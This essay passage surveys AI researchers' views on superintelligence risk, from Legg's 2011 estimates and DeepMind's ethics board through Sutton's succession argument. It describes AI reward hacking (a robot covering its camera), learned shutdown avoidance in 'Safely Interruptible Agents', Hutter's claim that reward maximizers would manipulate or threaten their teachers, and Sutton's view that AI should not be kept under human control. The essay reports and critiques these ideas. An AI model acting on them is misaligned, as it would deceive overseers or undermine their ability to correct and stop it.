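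Legg gave those figures in answer to a question only about AI that somebody had done badly, though people often quote them as his overall probability of doom. If he had also thought there was an even chance of AI being done badly, his overall risk would have been between 2.5 and 25 percent, but he gave no such number. By giving a range whose top is ten times its bottom, he also came close to admitting that he didn't know. Still, even the low end is much higher than Russell's "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

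Legg was less sure about an intelligence explosion. He expected the people who understood the first human-level machine to scale it up well beyond human ability, and thought the machine would probably improve itself only after that. He wrote that "we just don't know" whether self-improvement would then be very fast, or impossible because extra computing power brought sharply diminishing returns (in Bostrom's terms, because recalcitrance rose too steeply).

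Legg saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue" in working out how to make AI safe before trying to build it. He argued that it is hard to make something safe without knowing what it is, and nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone how a human-level AI would work. He accepted that some theoretical questions were already worth studying, but he expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI.

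One can accept Legg's point and still not want to build the technology. Engineers can study a family of designs on paper or in small models, and check which ones are safe before building any at full size. Researchers learned something useful from Russell's off-switch game, for example, without having a superintelligence to test it on. But the game doesn't explain how a real system would come to be uncertain about its objective, which depends on how people build it. Legg's point therefore limits how far early theory can go, but it doesn't follow that theory has to wait.

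Of the four claims, Legg accepted the ones about possibility and danger, and accepted the one about research with that reservation. His view on priority was mixed. He said the problem needed "much more" money than it was getting, but warned that money alone would not help much and could make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural, because few researchers expected human-level AI in their lifetimes, and serious study of its risks would stay on the fringe until they did.

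Legg thought AI risk received too little attention, but he also feared what more attention might do. He suggested that by the time mainstream researchers became concerned, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. Most others who wanted more attention for AI risk treated that attention as purely beneficial.

### How news reports quoted Legg

The press covered the interview after Google bought DeepMind. On January 26, 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had agreed to set up a board to oversee the technology. Three days later, the Huffington Post ran *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction* (Bosker, 2014).

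A summary of that story, NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* (2014), quotes Legg as predicting that "human extinction will probably occur" eventually, with technology likely playing a part. It omits his next sentence, in which he distinguished one year from a million. Its opening sentence calls the prediction ominous and "more befitting a ranting survivalist than an award-winning computer scientist".

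That December, Business Insider's *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears* (2014) cut the quotation at the same place. It also said Legg thought "the team's advances could be what finishes off the human race", although Legg had said "technology" and had not mentioned DeepMind's work.

Without the missing sentence, Legg's remark about the very long run reads as a forecast, which makes him sound surer than he was. Many people who don't worry about AI would agree that humanity will probably die out in the next million years. Readers should instead have been alarmed by the one estimate he offered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", but neither article printed it.

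A January 2017 Business Insider profile, summarized in NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, quoted Legg properly. By then he was leading DeepMind's safety work. He gave far fewer interviews than his co-founders, which is partly why people kept citing a single exchange he had with a blogger.

### The ethics board

The ethics board shows that DeepMind's founders wanted some control over how Google used their work. People can want that for several reasons, though articles of the time often treated the board as proof that the founders feared a catastrophe. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked whether the board was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to save humanity, and pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew.

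Hassabis gave a partial answer in a public lecture at the British Museum in November 2015. According to *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015), he said that DeepMind had joined Google partly because senior people there liked the idea of an ethics committee, and that DeepMind had "already ruled out obvious things such as military or intelligence applications". So weapons and spying were among his concerns from the start. He did not say that superintelligence was the reason for the committee.

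He said at the same lecture that Google had created the committee and would name its members "at some point", as Business Insider's *The CEO of Google's £400 million AI startup is going to meet* (2015) reported. Three years after the sale, DeepMind refused to tell The Guardian who sat on the committee, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. The researcher Andreas Kirsch later wrote that it held one informal meeting in 2015 and then lapsed. DeepMind was more open about a separate ethics unit it set up in October 2017. Bostrom was one of the unit's six outside fellows, according to the New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017).

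### Hassabis in his own words

In December 2014, a reporter for MIT Technology Review took the ethics board as a "strong indicator" that Hassabis expected swift progress toward a powerful new form of AI. Hassabis himself said, in remarks that 9to5Google reprinted, that people at Google "need to be cognizant of" the downsides, and that DeepMind was still playing Atari games but was "on the first rungs of the ladder".

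A few weeks later he contradicted the inference in print. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, a joint answer to Edge's annual question, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that human-level AI was not just around the corner, as some people were then predicting. They thought the remaining problems would take "a generation of talented researchers", which would give the field time to work through "the many subtle safety and ethical questions". They said everyone should think very seriously about safety, and that the reality was "not so extreme" as the doomsday images in the media.

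When Legg signed this joint statement, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, thirteen years later. The two positions are barely compatible, because a generation from 2015 still falls between his 50 percent and 90 percent dates. But the statement is much calmer in tone than his own interview, and it includes only what all three founders were willing to sign.

Hassabis gave a fuller account to the BBC in 2015, in an interview by Ahmed, *Google's Demis Hassabis*. He said there were "valid concerns", and that people should debate them decades before AI had any consequence worth worrying about. He worried less about people deliberately building systems to control weapons than about "unintended things", "something you might have missed", although the headline presented his warning as one about "misuse". This is close to Russell's concern about what an objective leaves out. Hassabis also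 thought researchers needed about a decade of experimental work on how to build a machine's goals and which values to give it. Until then he considered it "much too early to think about regulation".

At the British Museum, Hassabis said human-level AI was "many decades away" and again wanted the debate to start at once. Although Fusion had named him that year as its exception to the rule that AI people were unworried, Business Insider reported that he told the audience "most of the people worrying about this are not in the AI field" and that it was "easy to get carried away with science fiction scenarios". According to International Business Times' *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, he was sharper with The Times of London, saying he didn't find it very helpful when people who were brilliant in their own domains, such as Gates and Musk, commented on something "they actually know very little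 about".

Hassabis told the British Museum audience that he had talked with Hawking, who had seemed "quite reassured" about DeepMind's approach, but this is Hassabis's own impression and should be treated with care. According to a popular story, Hassabis left Musk speechless in 2012 by warning that a hostile AI could follow people to Mars. The New York Times published that second-hand account years later.

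Some time after Google became part of Alphabet in late 2015, Bloomberg's Jack Clark asked Hassabis how long "full AI" would take. As excerpted in Afflictor's *I’d Be Surprised If It Took More Than, Let’s Say, 100 Years*, Hassabis again said many decades, and that it might or might not come within his lifetime. Clark also asked whether he would give a superintelligence to the United Nations. Hassabis replied that control of the technology should ultimately "belong to the world", and that how to arrange this was a tricky question.

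### The Asilomar panel

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2015 open letter that Legg and Hassabis had signed, held a conference at Asilomar in California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) reproduces the program, which included an afternoon on "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" Legg spoke in that session and joined a panel on technical safety research. Hassabis sat on another panel with Bostrom, Musk, Russell and five others.

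When the moderator polled the panel, all nine members said they thought superintelligence was possible, according to Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*. Asked whether it would happen, seven said yes, Bostrom said "probably", and Musk made a joke. Several expected it to take years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, while others expected it to take only days.

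Guerreschi misreported the answers to that last question in *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, writing that everyone on the panel thought superintelligence "may be just years or a decade away". The answers about "years" referred to the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, not to when human-level AI would arrive. A reader relying on Guerreschi's introduction would think Hassabis had dropped his "many decades" by January 2017, but Hassabis's answer to that question is no evidence that he had.

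According to Guerreschi's partial transcript, Hassabis wanted the most capable developers to agree on safety procedures, or perhaps to spend three years verifying their systems. He called coordination a core problem to tackle now, to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut safety because it doesn't make the AI more capable. He thought national governments would find it hard to coordinate, and that people had given too little thought to who would set the goals of such systems.

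This goes beyond anything he had said in 2015. It treats advanced AI as dangerous enough to justify pausing for years before release. He also signed the principles from the conference, which 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) prints in full. One calls for developers to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and another requires planning for catastrophic or existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Someone who believed the expected impact was tiny could accept that wording, and LeCun signed it too. Hassabis's remarks on the panel are therefore better evidence of his views than his signature.

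Between 2014 and 2017, Hassabis accepted that superintelligence was possible and that safety research should start early. He was vaguer about the danger. He spoke of valid concerns and harmful races but gave no probability, and he put at least as much effort into calming people down as into warning them.

### OpenAI's founding statement

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. In February of that year, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His warning was as strong as any of the period, but Altman was not an AI researcher. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) introduces him as president of Y Combinator, a startup investor, and co-founder of a location-based social networking app.

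OpenAI's founders also included AI researchers, among them its research director, Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the founding statement with the engineer Greg Brockman. The statement is milder than Altman's blog and never mentions superintelligence or extinction. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that AI might in the extreme case match people at virtually every intellectual task, and that the damage human-level AI could do if built or used incorrectly is as hard to imagine as its benefits. The statement supports the possibility of human-level AI and some version of the claim that it could be dangerous, but anyone who cites it as a warning about superintelligence is reading Altman's and Musk's views into it.

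### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and DeepMind's first papers

The best-known technical safety paper of the time has even less to say about superintelligence. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, both then at Google, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in June 2016 with colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that nobody intended and that comes from poor design, and they illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

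- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it earns points for seeing no mess, so it covers its camera.
- Limited supervision: it should throw out candy wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask its owner about every object.
- Safe exploration: it can experiment with its mop, but not in an electrical outlet.
- Changed conditions: it learned to clean offices and now works on a factory floor.

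The vase is a small-scale example of Russell's omitted variable. The paper cites Bostrom's book as an example of the extreme scenarios that had dominated public discussion, and argues that researchers can discuss accidents productively without them. This made the subject respectable to people who disliked talk of superintelligence. It also means the paper doesn't show what its authors thought about superintelligence. Some six months later Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI, was on a panel at Asilomar titled "What could go wrong with AGI and how can these problems be avoided?"

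DeepMind's early papers were similarly practical, although a couple of them addressed a problem that Russell and Bostrom had raised. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published "Safely Interruptible Agents", which studied how to keep a learning machine from resisting human intervention. The World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016) described the paper for general readers.

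Orseau and Armstrong's example is a warehouse robot. Suppose it gets 1 point a day for carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains every other day, and on wet days a person switches the robot off before it has gained any points outside. If the robot counts those zeros, outdoor work averages only 0.5 points, so it learns to stay indoors and thereby avoids being switched off, even though it has no concept of an off switch. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning methods don't have this problem, because those methods judge an action by the best choice available afterward, whatever the person forced the robot to do. Other methods need a small change to prevent it.

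This result concerns learning from experience. It does not cover a machine that understands the switch and plans around it, a case Russell's off-switch game addresses.

In 2017 Legg and several DeepMind colleagues worked with Amodei and Paul Christiano of OpenAI on teaching a machine from human judgments. A person repeatedly watched two short clips and picked the better one, and about 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without anyone writing a score for it. Late that year Legg and seven co-authors published a set of small grid-based games to test safety. Fortune (2017) reported that the aims included learning how to turn a system off and how to prevent unintended side effects. In each game the program receives one score, while the researchers keep a second, hidden score that measures what they actually want. Two of the best learning programs of the day did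 well on the first score but often badly on the hidden one.

### Why build what you fear?

Several of these people thought AI might destroy humanity and went on building it. Altman gave the core of the argument for doing so in a private email to Musk in May 2015, which became public years later in their legal dispute. He wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first.

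The argument assumes that somebody will build human-level AI whatever worried people do. Hassabis defended this assumption when he explained why he had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He said that only the signers would have stopped and that nobody could have checked on the rest of the world. He added that chips would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, so afterward a lone programmer might have a data center's worth of computing power at home. This is Muehlhauser and Bostrom's hardware argument. It counts against a pause that covers only software, but a treaty could also restrict chips.

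Next, whoever leads must have real influence over how safe the technology is. OpenAI's founders relied on this when they said in their founding statement that the world would need a leading institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Legg's chicken-and-egg point is another reason to be among the leaders. If safety research depends on knowing how advanced systems work, the people with the most advanced systems can do the best safety research.

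The newcomer also has to be more careful than the developer it displaces, and its arrival must not create more danger than its care removes. Some invented numbers show how these depend on each other. Say the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless developer leads and 10 percent if a careful one does. A careful newcomer with a one-in-four chance of taking the lead lowers the overall risk by 2.5 points (a quarter of the ten-point difference). If its entry makes everyone hurry and this adds 3 points, the world ends up worse off, even though the newcomer really is careful. In general:

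entering helps only if (chance of taking the lead) × (risk if careless − risk if careful) > risk added by entering

Nobody knew any of these quantities in 2015, and founders are poorly placed to estimate them. DeepMind's founders thought they would be careful, and OpenAI's founders thought they would be more careful than Google, which by then owned DeepMind. Both groups could reason this way in good faith, and together they produced the competition that Legg had feared in 2011. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers increasingly believed by September 2026 that they could not safely slow the race by themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

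A defender can plausibly reply that the race would have come anyway, since Google, Facebook and Baidu were already spending heavily on AI in 2014. But this also weakens the case for joining, because one more careful competitor would then probably have done little to slow the race.

Money is a separate problem, because a developer can be careful only while it controls its own decisions, and frontier AI needs more computing power than a small independent company can afford. According to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* in 1843 magazine, Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind Google's cash and computers without giving up control. He also obtained a pledge that the military would not use DeepMind's AI. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reported that a decade later the pledge was gone and Google was selling AI services to the US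 and Israeli militaries. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for essentially any lawful purpose, and the safety researcher Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over it. Hassabis maintained that the lab's principles had not changed. OpenAI's founding statement had described it as free from any need to make a financial return, but it created a for-profit arm in 2019.

Influence inside a large company may still be worth something, and DeepMind's safety papers might not exist without Google's money. But that argument only works if careful people are in charge when caution requires sacrifice, and the military pledge gives little reason to expect that they will be.

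Some critics suspected that the warnings were publicity, because saying your product might end the world implies that it is powerful. This explanation fits Legg badly. He gave his figures to a blogger before DeepMind had a product or a buyer, and then largely avoided the press. He did raise the subject in job interviews to see how applicants reacted, and told TIME in 2023 that many people had found such talk "completely bonkers". The explanation fits Hassabis in 2015 no better, since he was mostly telling audiences not to be frightened. If commercial interest shaped what he said then, it may have made him understate his concern.

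### Legg and Hassabis in 2025 and 2026

In May 2023, Legg and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. It was far blunter than anything Hassabis had said in public between 2014 and 2017.

Legg has changed his mind least. He told TIME that year that he still saw a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028, and a 70 percent chance of solving the problem of making such systems behave as intended by then. In April 2025 he co-wrote a Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety that treated harm severe enough to end humanity as a possibility to plan for. At the end of 2025 he repeated the 2028 forecast, for what he now calls "minimal AGI".

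Hassabis has moved much further. His 2015 estimate was "many decades", but at Davos he gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe, and that rules work only if most nations agree to them. In a conversation at Stanford in June 2026, he warned of a race to the bottom among the companies (McDowell, 2026).

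Hassabis no longer thinks it is too early to regulate. In a 2026 essay he proposed an American standards body, modeled on the one that oversees stockbrokers, to test the most advanced models. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if things became serious enough. He wrote that developers would need safeguards to keep control of systems that improve themselves, and that neither the field nor society was allowing enough time to get this right. Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the admission but complained that Hassabis had written only that "experts disagree", without saying that they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5 percent or above 50 percent.

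In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026), and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab.

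## Expecting superintelligence without treating it as a disaster: Richard Sutton and others

Hassabis thought the world should ultimately control advanced AI, but Richard Sutton expected that nobody would control all of it and wanted people to accept that. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning and later shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Three other established researchers, Hans Moravec, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, also expected machines to outgrow human control, and none of them was nearly as alarmed as Russell. These researchers fit neither group in press articles that divided the field into the worried and the unworried.

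### Sutton's talk in Puerto Rico

Sutton spoke at a conference held in Puerto Rico from January 2 to 5, 2015. Its program is the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). Participants could repeat what they heard but not identify who had said it. The organizers later released the speakers' slides, as the LessWrong post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"* announced, so Sutton's are public. They are terse, and he may have added qualifications aloud.

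In *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton argued that if people are biological machines, researchers will eventually work out how people function and then improve on the design. He put the chance of this at about 90 percent, the exception being that humanity might destroy itself first. Otherwise he expected economic incentives to push toward human-level and then superhuman AI. He doubted that anyone could forbid it, because there was "too much value, too many independent actors".

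Sutton said that no one knew when human-level AI would arrive, but his educated guess was a 25 percent chance by 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2040, and a 10 percent chance that it would never come. He called this "a significant chance within all of our expected lifetimes" and advised his audience to allow for it in their career plans. He also extended the trend in the strength of Go programs to forecast a computer world champion in 2025, but AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

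Sutton called the last part of the talk "The hard problem: Sharing power". He wrote that the AIs "will not all be under our control". Alexander's 2015 list dropped the word "all", which makes the claim much stronger. Sutton expected the AIs to compete and cooperate with us much as other people do, though with "greater diversity and asymmetries", and he wanted social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make this work out well. He thought conventional humans would inevitably become less important, and he advised them to lose their sense of entitlement and include AIs in their circle of empathy.

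### Superintelligent slaves and superintelligent adversaries

Many people at the conference wanted to find ways of keeping advanced AI under control. Sutton told them that they were "trying to make slavery work". His argument, with two unstated steps filled in, goes like this:

1. A slave is someone who works for another against their will, and who would stop if nobody forced them.
2. A superintelligence that people force to serve them is a slave. (Unstated.)
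3. Slavery is inherently adversarial.
4. So if we make superintelligent slaves, "then we will have super-intelligent adversaries".
5. Slavery can fail spectacularly in the long run, and it is likelier to fail when the slave is cleverer than the master. (The second half is unstated.)
6. Therefore people should share power with such machines instead of trying to own them.

The weakest step is the second, because Sutton's definition of a slave requires a will that opposes the work. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a designer could in principle build a machine that wants only to be useful. Nobody would have to force it to work, so it would not be a slave by Sutton's definition. McAllester had something like this in mind when he proposed testing a "servant mission" on early, weak AIs, in a blog post that *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes. Two decades earlier, in a 1995 Wired article that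 Elon University excerpts, Moravec had predicted that with the right laws for robots, people would live, "at least for a while", like slave owners whose servants never complain and are always eager to please.

It may be distasteful to create a being that wants only to serve, but that is a moral objection and doesn't give the being a reason to fight us.

The second step is more plausible for the machines Sutton studies. A reinforcement learning agent works for a reward that someone else gives it. Like the cleaning robot that covers its camera, it may seek the reward without doing the task. The operator then has to keep it from rewarding itself, which is a conflict of interest even if the agent resents nobody. Hutter thought that an agent which purely maximized reward would likely manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more.

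But Sutton's remedy does not follow, because freeing a machine removes only the part of the conflict that comes from holding it captive. In Russell's argument, a superintelligent machine also becomes an adversary, but without any coercion, because its objective leaves out something people need. With full legal rights, Bostrom's paperclip maximizer would still want to turn the atoms in people's bodies into paperclips.

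Power-sharing also works best between parties who can hurt each other. Suppose an AI can either trade with people, which is worth 10 to it, or fight them for resources worth 100. If it has a 50% chance of winning and would suffer damage worth 60, fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10, so it trades. If it has a 99% chance of winning and would suffer damage worth 5, fighting is worth 94, so it fights. Courts protect weak people from strong ones because someone even stronger enforces the judgment. Sutton's mechanisms would therefore need enforcers who could restrain a superintelligence, most likely other superintelligences with an interest in keeping the rules. Sutton mentions this imbalance of power in his slides but doesn't say how to address it.

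### Moravec: machines as heirs

Moravec had been predicting since the 1980s that robots would overtake people. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he compared the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates and expected growing computer power to produce robots that learn like mammals within 50 years. Five years later he forecast human-level machines by 2040. According to a review in The Futurist (1999), robots would do all our work by 2050 and humanity could enjoy a long, idyllic retirement, although people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or as pets.

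Moravec did not consider this a tragedy, because he thought of the robots as family. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that intelligent machines would grow from us and "share our goals and values", so we could regard them as "children of our minds" and would want them to surpass us. He expected some people to join them by moving their minds into computers.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that Moravec's earlier book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose twice called its ideas "horrific".

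Moravec's optimism depends on the phrase about goals and values. Parents who are glad to see their children surpass them usually assume that the children will share some of their values. Moravec assumed that machines would inherit our values along with our skills, but Russell's complaint was that nobody knew how to arrange this. If Russell is right, the machines would come after us without carrying on our values.

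### Hutter: competition, and the price of a life

Marcus Hutter, a professor at the Australian National University, is best known for AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that makes the best possible decisions in any environment, given unlimited computing power. He and Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and AIXI scores highest on their measure. No real computer can run AIXI, but Hutter used it to reason about what extremely capable agents would do.

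In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) thought a technological explosion might happen this century, and gave the argument for it that he found most compelling. If computer speeds double with every two years of research, and AIs do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, speed would become infinite after four years. The laws of physics would prevent that, but computers in 2012 were far enough from their physical limits to allow enormous change. Hutter warned that this explosion of speed might not be an explosion of intelligence.

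Developers could try out many goals on the first such machines, but "ultimately we will lose control", he wrote, because the machines would build more machines. Machines with the goal of acquiring computing resources would get more of them than machines with other goals, and would spread. Before long, most of them would compete for resources and limit their hostility only when it served their own interests. He compared this to human societies, which mostly replaced war with economic competition once modern weapons made most wars a loss for both sides.

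A small difference in goals can be enough for one AI to outgrow another. If two AIs start at equal size, and one reinvests everything and grows 10 percent a year while the other spends some of its income on human welfare and grows 8 percent, the first will be about six times as large after a century and nearly forty times as large after two. An AI that cares about people has one good way to keep up, which is to reinvest everything now and help people later. Competition would then not eliminate its values, but people would go without its help in the meantime.

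Hutter also asked what would happen to humans who stayed outside the machine world. If the machines turned a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, humans would watch from a fairly safe distance, unable to understand what they saw. If the machines kept turning more matter into computers, humans would have to compete with them for it. People could flee for a time, but the expansion would eventually become too fast to escape, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence".

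He also predicted that life would become less valuable. He argued that we value a life partly because it is so hard to replace, whereas copying a software mind would cost almost nothing. He joked that governments would stop paying his salary once a digital version of him could do the same research for free. Someone with a backup from yesterday might try something deadly for fun, since they would lose at most a day. He thought that having so many copies might make it ethically acceptable to freeze AIs, experiment on them or kill them.

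This argument confuses how hard a life is to replace with how much it is worth. The birth of an identical twin does not halve the value of the first child. Backups make death a smaller loss for those who have them, but an ordinary human without one would lose as much as ever. Hutter does give a reason to expect a society of copies to treat lives carelessly, and ordinary humans might well suffer from habits formed among beings who can be restored.

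Hutter would not say whether any of this was desirable. He doubted that people had much choice, and asked, "Can evolutionary forces be beaten?" He could imagine a more peaceful world in which cooperation replaced competition, but only if violators were quickly eliminated, which might require a single world government and severe limits on privacy and freedom.

### Schmidhuber and the Gödel machine

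Jürgen Schmidhuber helped invent the neural networks that big technology companies were using for speech recognition and translation by 2015. He had long worked at the Swiss institute where Legg earned his doctorate and Hutter had done research. When asked about AI risk in a Reddit Q&A in March 2015, he replied that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" and suggested that one of his own inventions might help a little.

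The invention was a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. It works in four steps:

1. Programmers give the machine ordinary software for its task, a utility function, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what they know about its surroundings.
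2. A proof searcher, which is part of the same software, goes through possible rewrites and possible proofs about them.
3. It looks for a proof that

   expected utility of switching to the rewrite now > expected utility of keeping the present code and searching on

4. When it finds one, it runs the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

For example, suppose a machine with 100 hours left earns one point an hour. A rewrite would take 10 hours to install and then double its earnings. Switching yields 90 × 2 = 180 points against 100, so the machine switches if it can prove this. With only 15 hours left, switching would yield 5 × 2 = 10 points against 15, so it keeps its present code. The value of keeping the present code includes the chance of finding something better later, so a rewrite that passes the test is also better than waiting. Schmidhuber proved that such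 a change is the best available in this sense, provided the axioms are consistent.

A Gödel machine can even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standards of the old one. Suppose its utility function counts factories and ignores forests, the kind of omission Russell worried about. The machine would reject a change that made it value forests, because it would end up with fewer factories. It would keep its goals through every rewrite, whether they were good or bad. Schmidhuber said that people have a chance "in the beginning" to set it on the right path, but his design does not specify which goals they should give it.

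There is also a practical obstacle, because the machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful, whether because no proof exists or because it runs out of time. Schmidhuber replied that if there is no proof, humans cannot do much either, but engineers constantly adopt changes that they have only tested. His theorem does not guarantee that AI systems that improve by trial and error will keep the same goals.

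Schmidhuber did not expect even a working Gödel machine to make the world safe, because anyone could copy it. A proof about one machine's code does not establish how many such machines will behave together. In an earlier interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he quoted his own prediction that attempts to ensure there would be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". Once somebody published a recipe for a self-improving machine that accepted any utility function, many users would choose different ones, often in ways that conflicted with what other people wanted. He said on Reddit that those machines would compete, and that some utility functions would suit the physical universe better than others and find a niche. Hutter made the same argument about selection.

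Yet Schmidhuber called himself an optimist. In an answer reprinted in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he wrote that there was probably "no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than humans", but he hoped for few conflicts. He expected clever machines to be interested mostly in one another, as people are interested in people and not in ants. People kill the few ants that invade their homes but have not wiped ants out. He also thought robots would have better places to go, because oxygen rusts them, the Earth gets less than a billionth of the sun's light, and the asteroid belt is full of building material.

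Hutter's paper gives a reason to doubt this, because he expected competing agents to use up whatever resources were available. Even a billionth of the sun's light would add to their supply, and the machines would start out on Earth. The comparison with ants is not very reassuring either, because people don't check for ants before pouring concrete. Schmidhuber's hope is reasonable if there is a limit to what the machines would use, or if taking the Earth would be more trouble than it is worth to them.

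### Can someone accept losing control and still take the risk seriously?

The four men's positions are easier to compare claim by claim:

| | Possibility | Danger | Research | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton, 2015 | Yes | Yes, if people try to enslave AIs | Yes, on institutions for sharing power | Called sharing power "the hard problem" |
| Moravec, 1990s | Yes, by 2050 | Expected machines to displace people, and welcomed it | Yes, on laws for robots | Thought writing those laws would be the century's great task |
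| Hutter, 2012 | Yes, perhaps this century | Saw a threat to humans, but did not judge the outcome | Yes, on the mathematics of ideal agents | Took no position |
| Schmidhuber, 2015 | Yes | Found the concern reasonable, but was hopeful | Offered a partial tool | Doubted that anyone could guarantee friendly AI |

There is a good case that they took the risk seriously. All four accepted that superintelligence was possible and expected that people would not be able to keep it in check, which is what makes it frightening to Bostrom. Sutton warned an audience of his peers about superintelligent adversaries and asked for new institutions. Sutton and Hutter do not fit easily into Popular Science's picture of an unworried field.

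On the other hand, a risk is a chance of something bad, so a person who would be content to see machines replace us has not accepted that superintelligence is dangerous, however vividly he describes the replacement. Moravec is the clearest example. Counting Sutton as a supporter of research on controlling AI would also be misleading, since he told the people doing it that they were making a mistake.

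These researchers' expertise bears on whether people can keep control of much cleverer machines, which is partly a technical question. It gives them no special authority on whether losing control would be terrible, because that depends on what one values. A reader who wants humanity to survive can therefore find Sutton's forecast alarming even though Sutton does not. Whether humanity would lose its future also depends on who belongs to humanity, and a future that belongs to intelligent machines may not be a loss if they count as our descendants.

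Sutton, Schmidhuber, Hutter and Moravec are all good evidence that respected researchers took superintelligence seriously. Sutton and Schmidhuber are also moderate evidence that such researchers worried about the danger. Hutter described a danger without objecting to it, and Moravec does not belong on any list of worried researchers.

### Sutton on succession, 2016 to 2026

Sutton (2016) wrote in the abstract of a Vancouver lecture, *The Future of AI*, that superintelligences were not imminent but "may well occur within our lifetimes". At a conference in Toronto in 2023, he proposed treating some AIs as citizens, but not others, such as self-driving cars. He called it arrogant to presume that human goals are best, and suggested that AIs might become our "successors", as Rifat reported in *What is the future of AI alignment?*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who shared the stage, added that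 smarter beings had almost never in history exterminated less smart ones. But people have driven many species to extinction, mostly by hunting them or taking their land, and usually without planning to.

The idea that AI will succeed humanity had become a formal argument by 2025, when Sutton laid it out for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organization speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
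2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that AI or AI-enhanced people will inevitably succeed humans. The possibility of enhanced people makes this milder than it sounds, since they would still be people of a sort.

Sutton's first step is too weak to support his argument, because countries that disagree about almost everything have still managed to limit particular technologies. The anthropologist Xiang Biao made this objection when Sutton repeated the four steps at a forum in Beijing in June 2026. According to Sina's transcript of the debate, Xiang expected social strain and geopolitical danger to force the great powers to step back, as they had with nuclear weapons. The fourth step assumes that AIs will pursue their own goals,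 but if they only carry out instructions, the power goes to whoever gives the instructions.

Patel accepted all four steps but pointed out that they leave open which successors we get. The Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution both brought change, he said, and he would want to know which kind to expect. He suggested giving AIs sound values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said that people still manage to teach their children honesty. Sutton agreed that outcomes could be bad, that we should try to make the future good, and that any change should be voluntary. The last condition is hard to meet, because people cannot refuse a transition that nobody can prevent.

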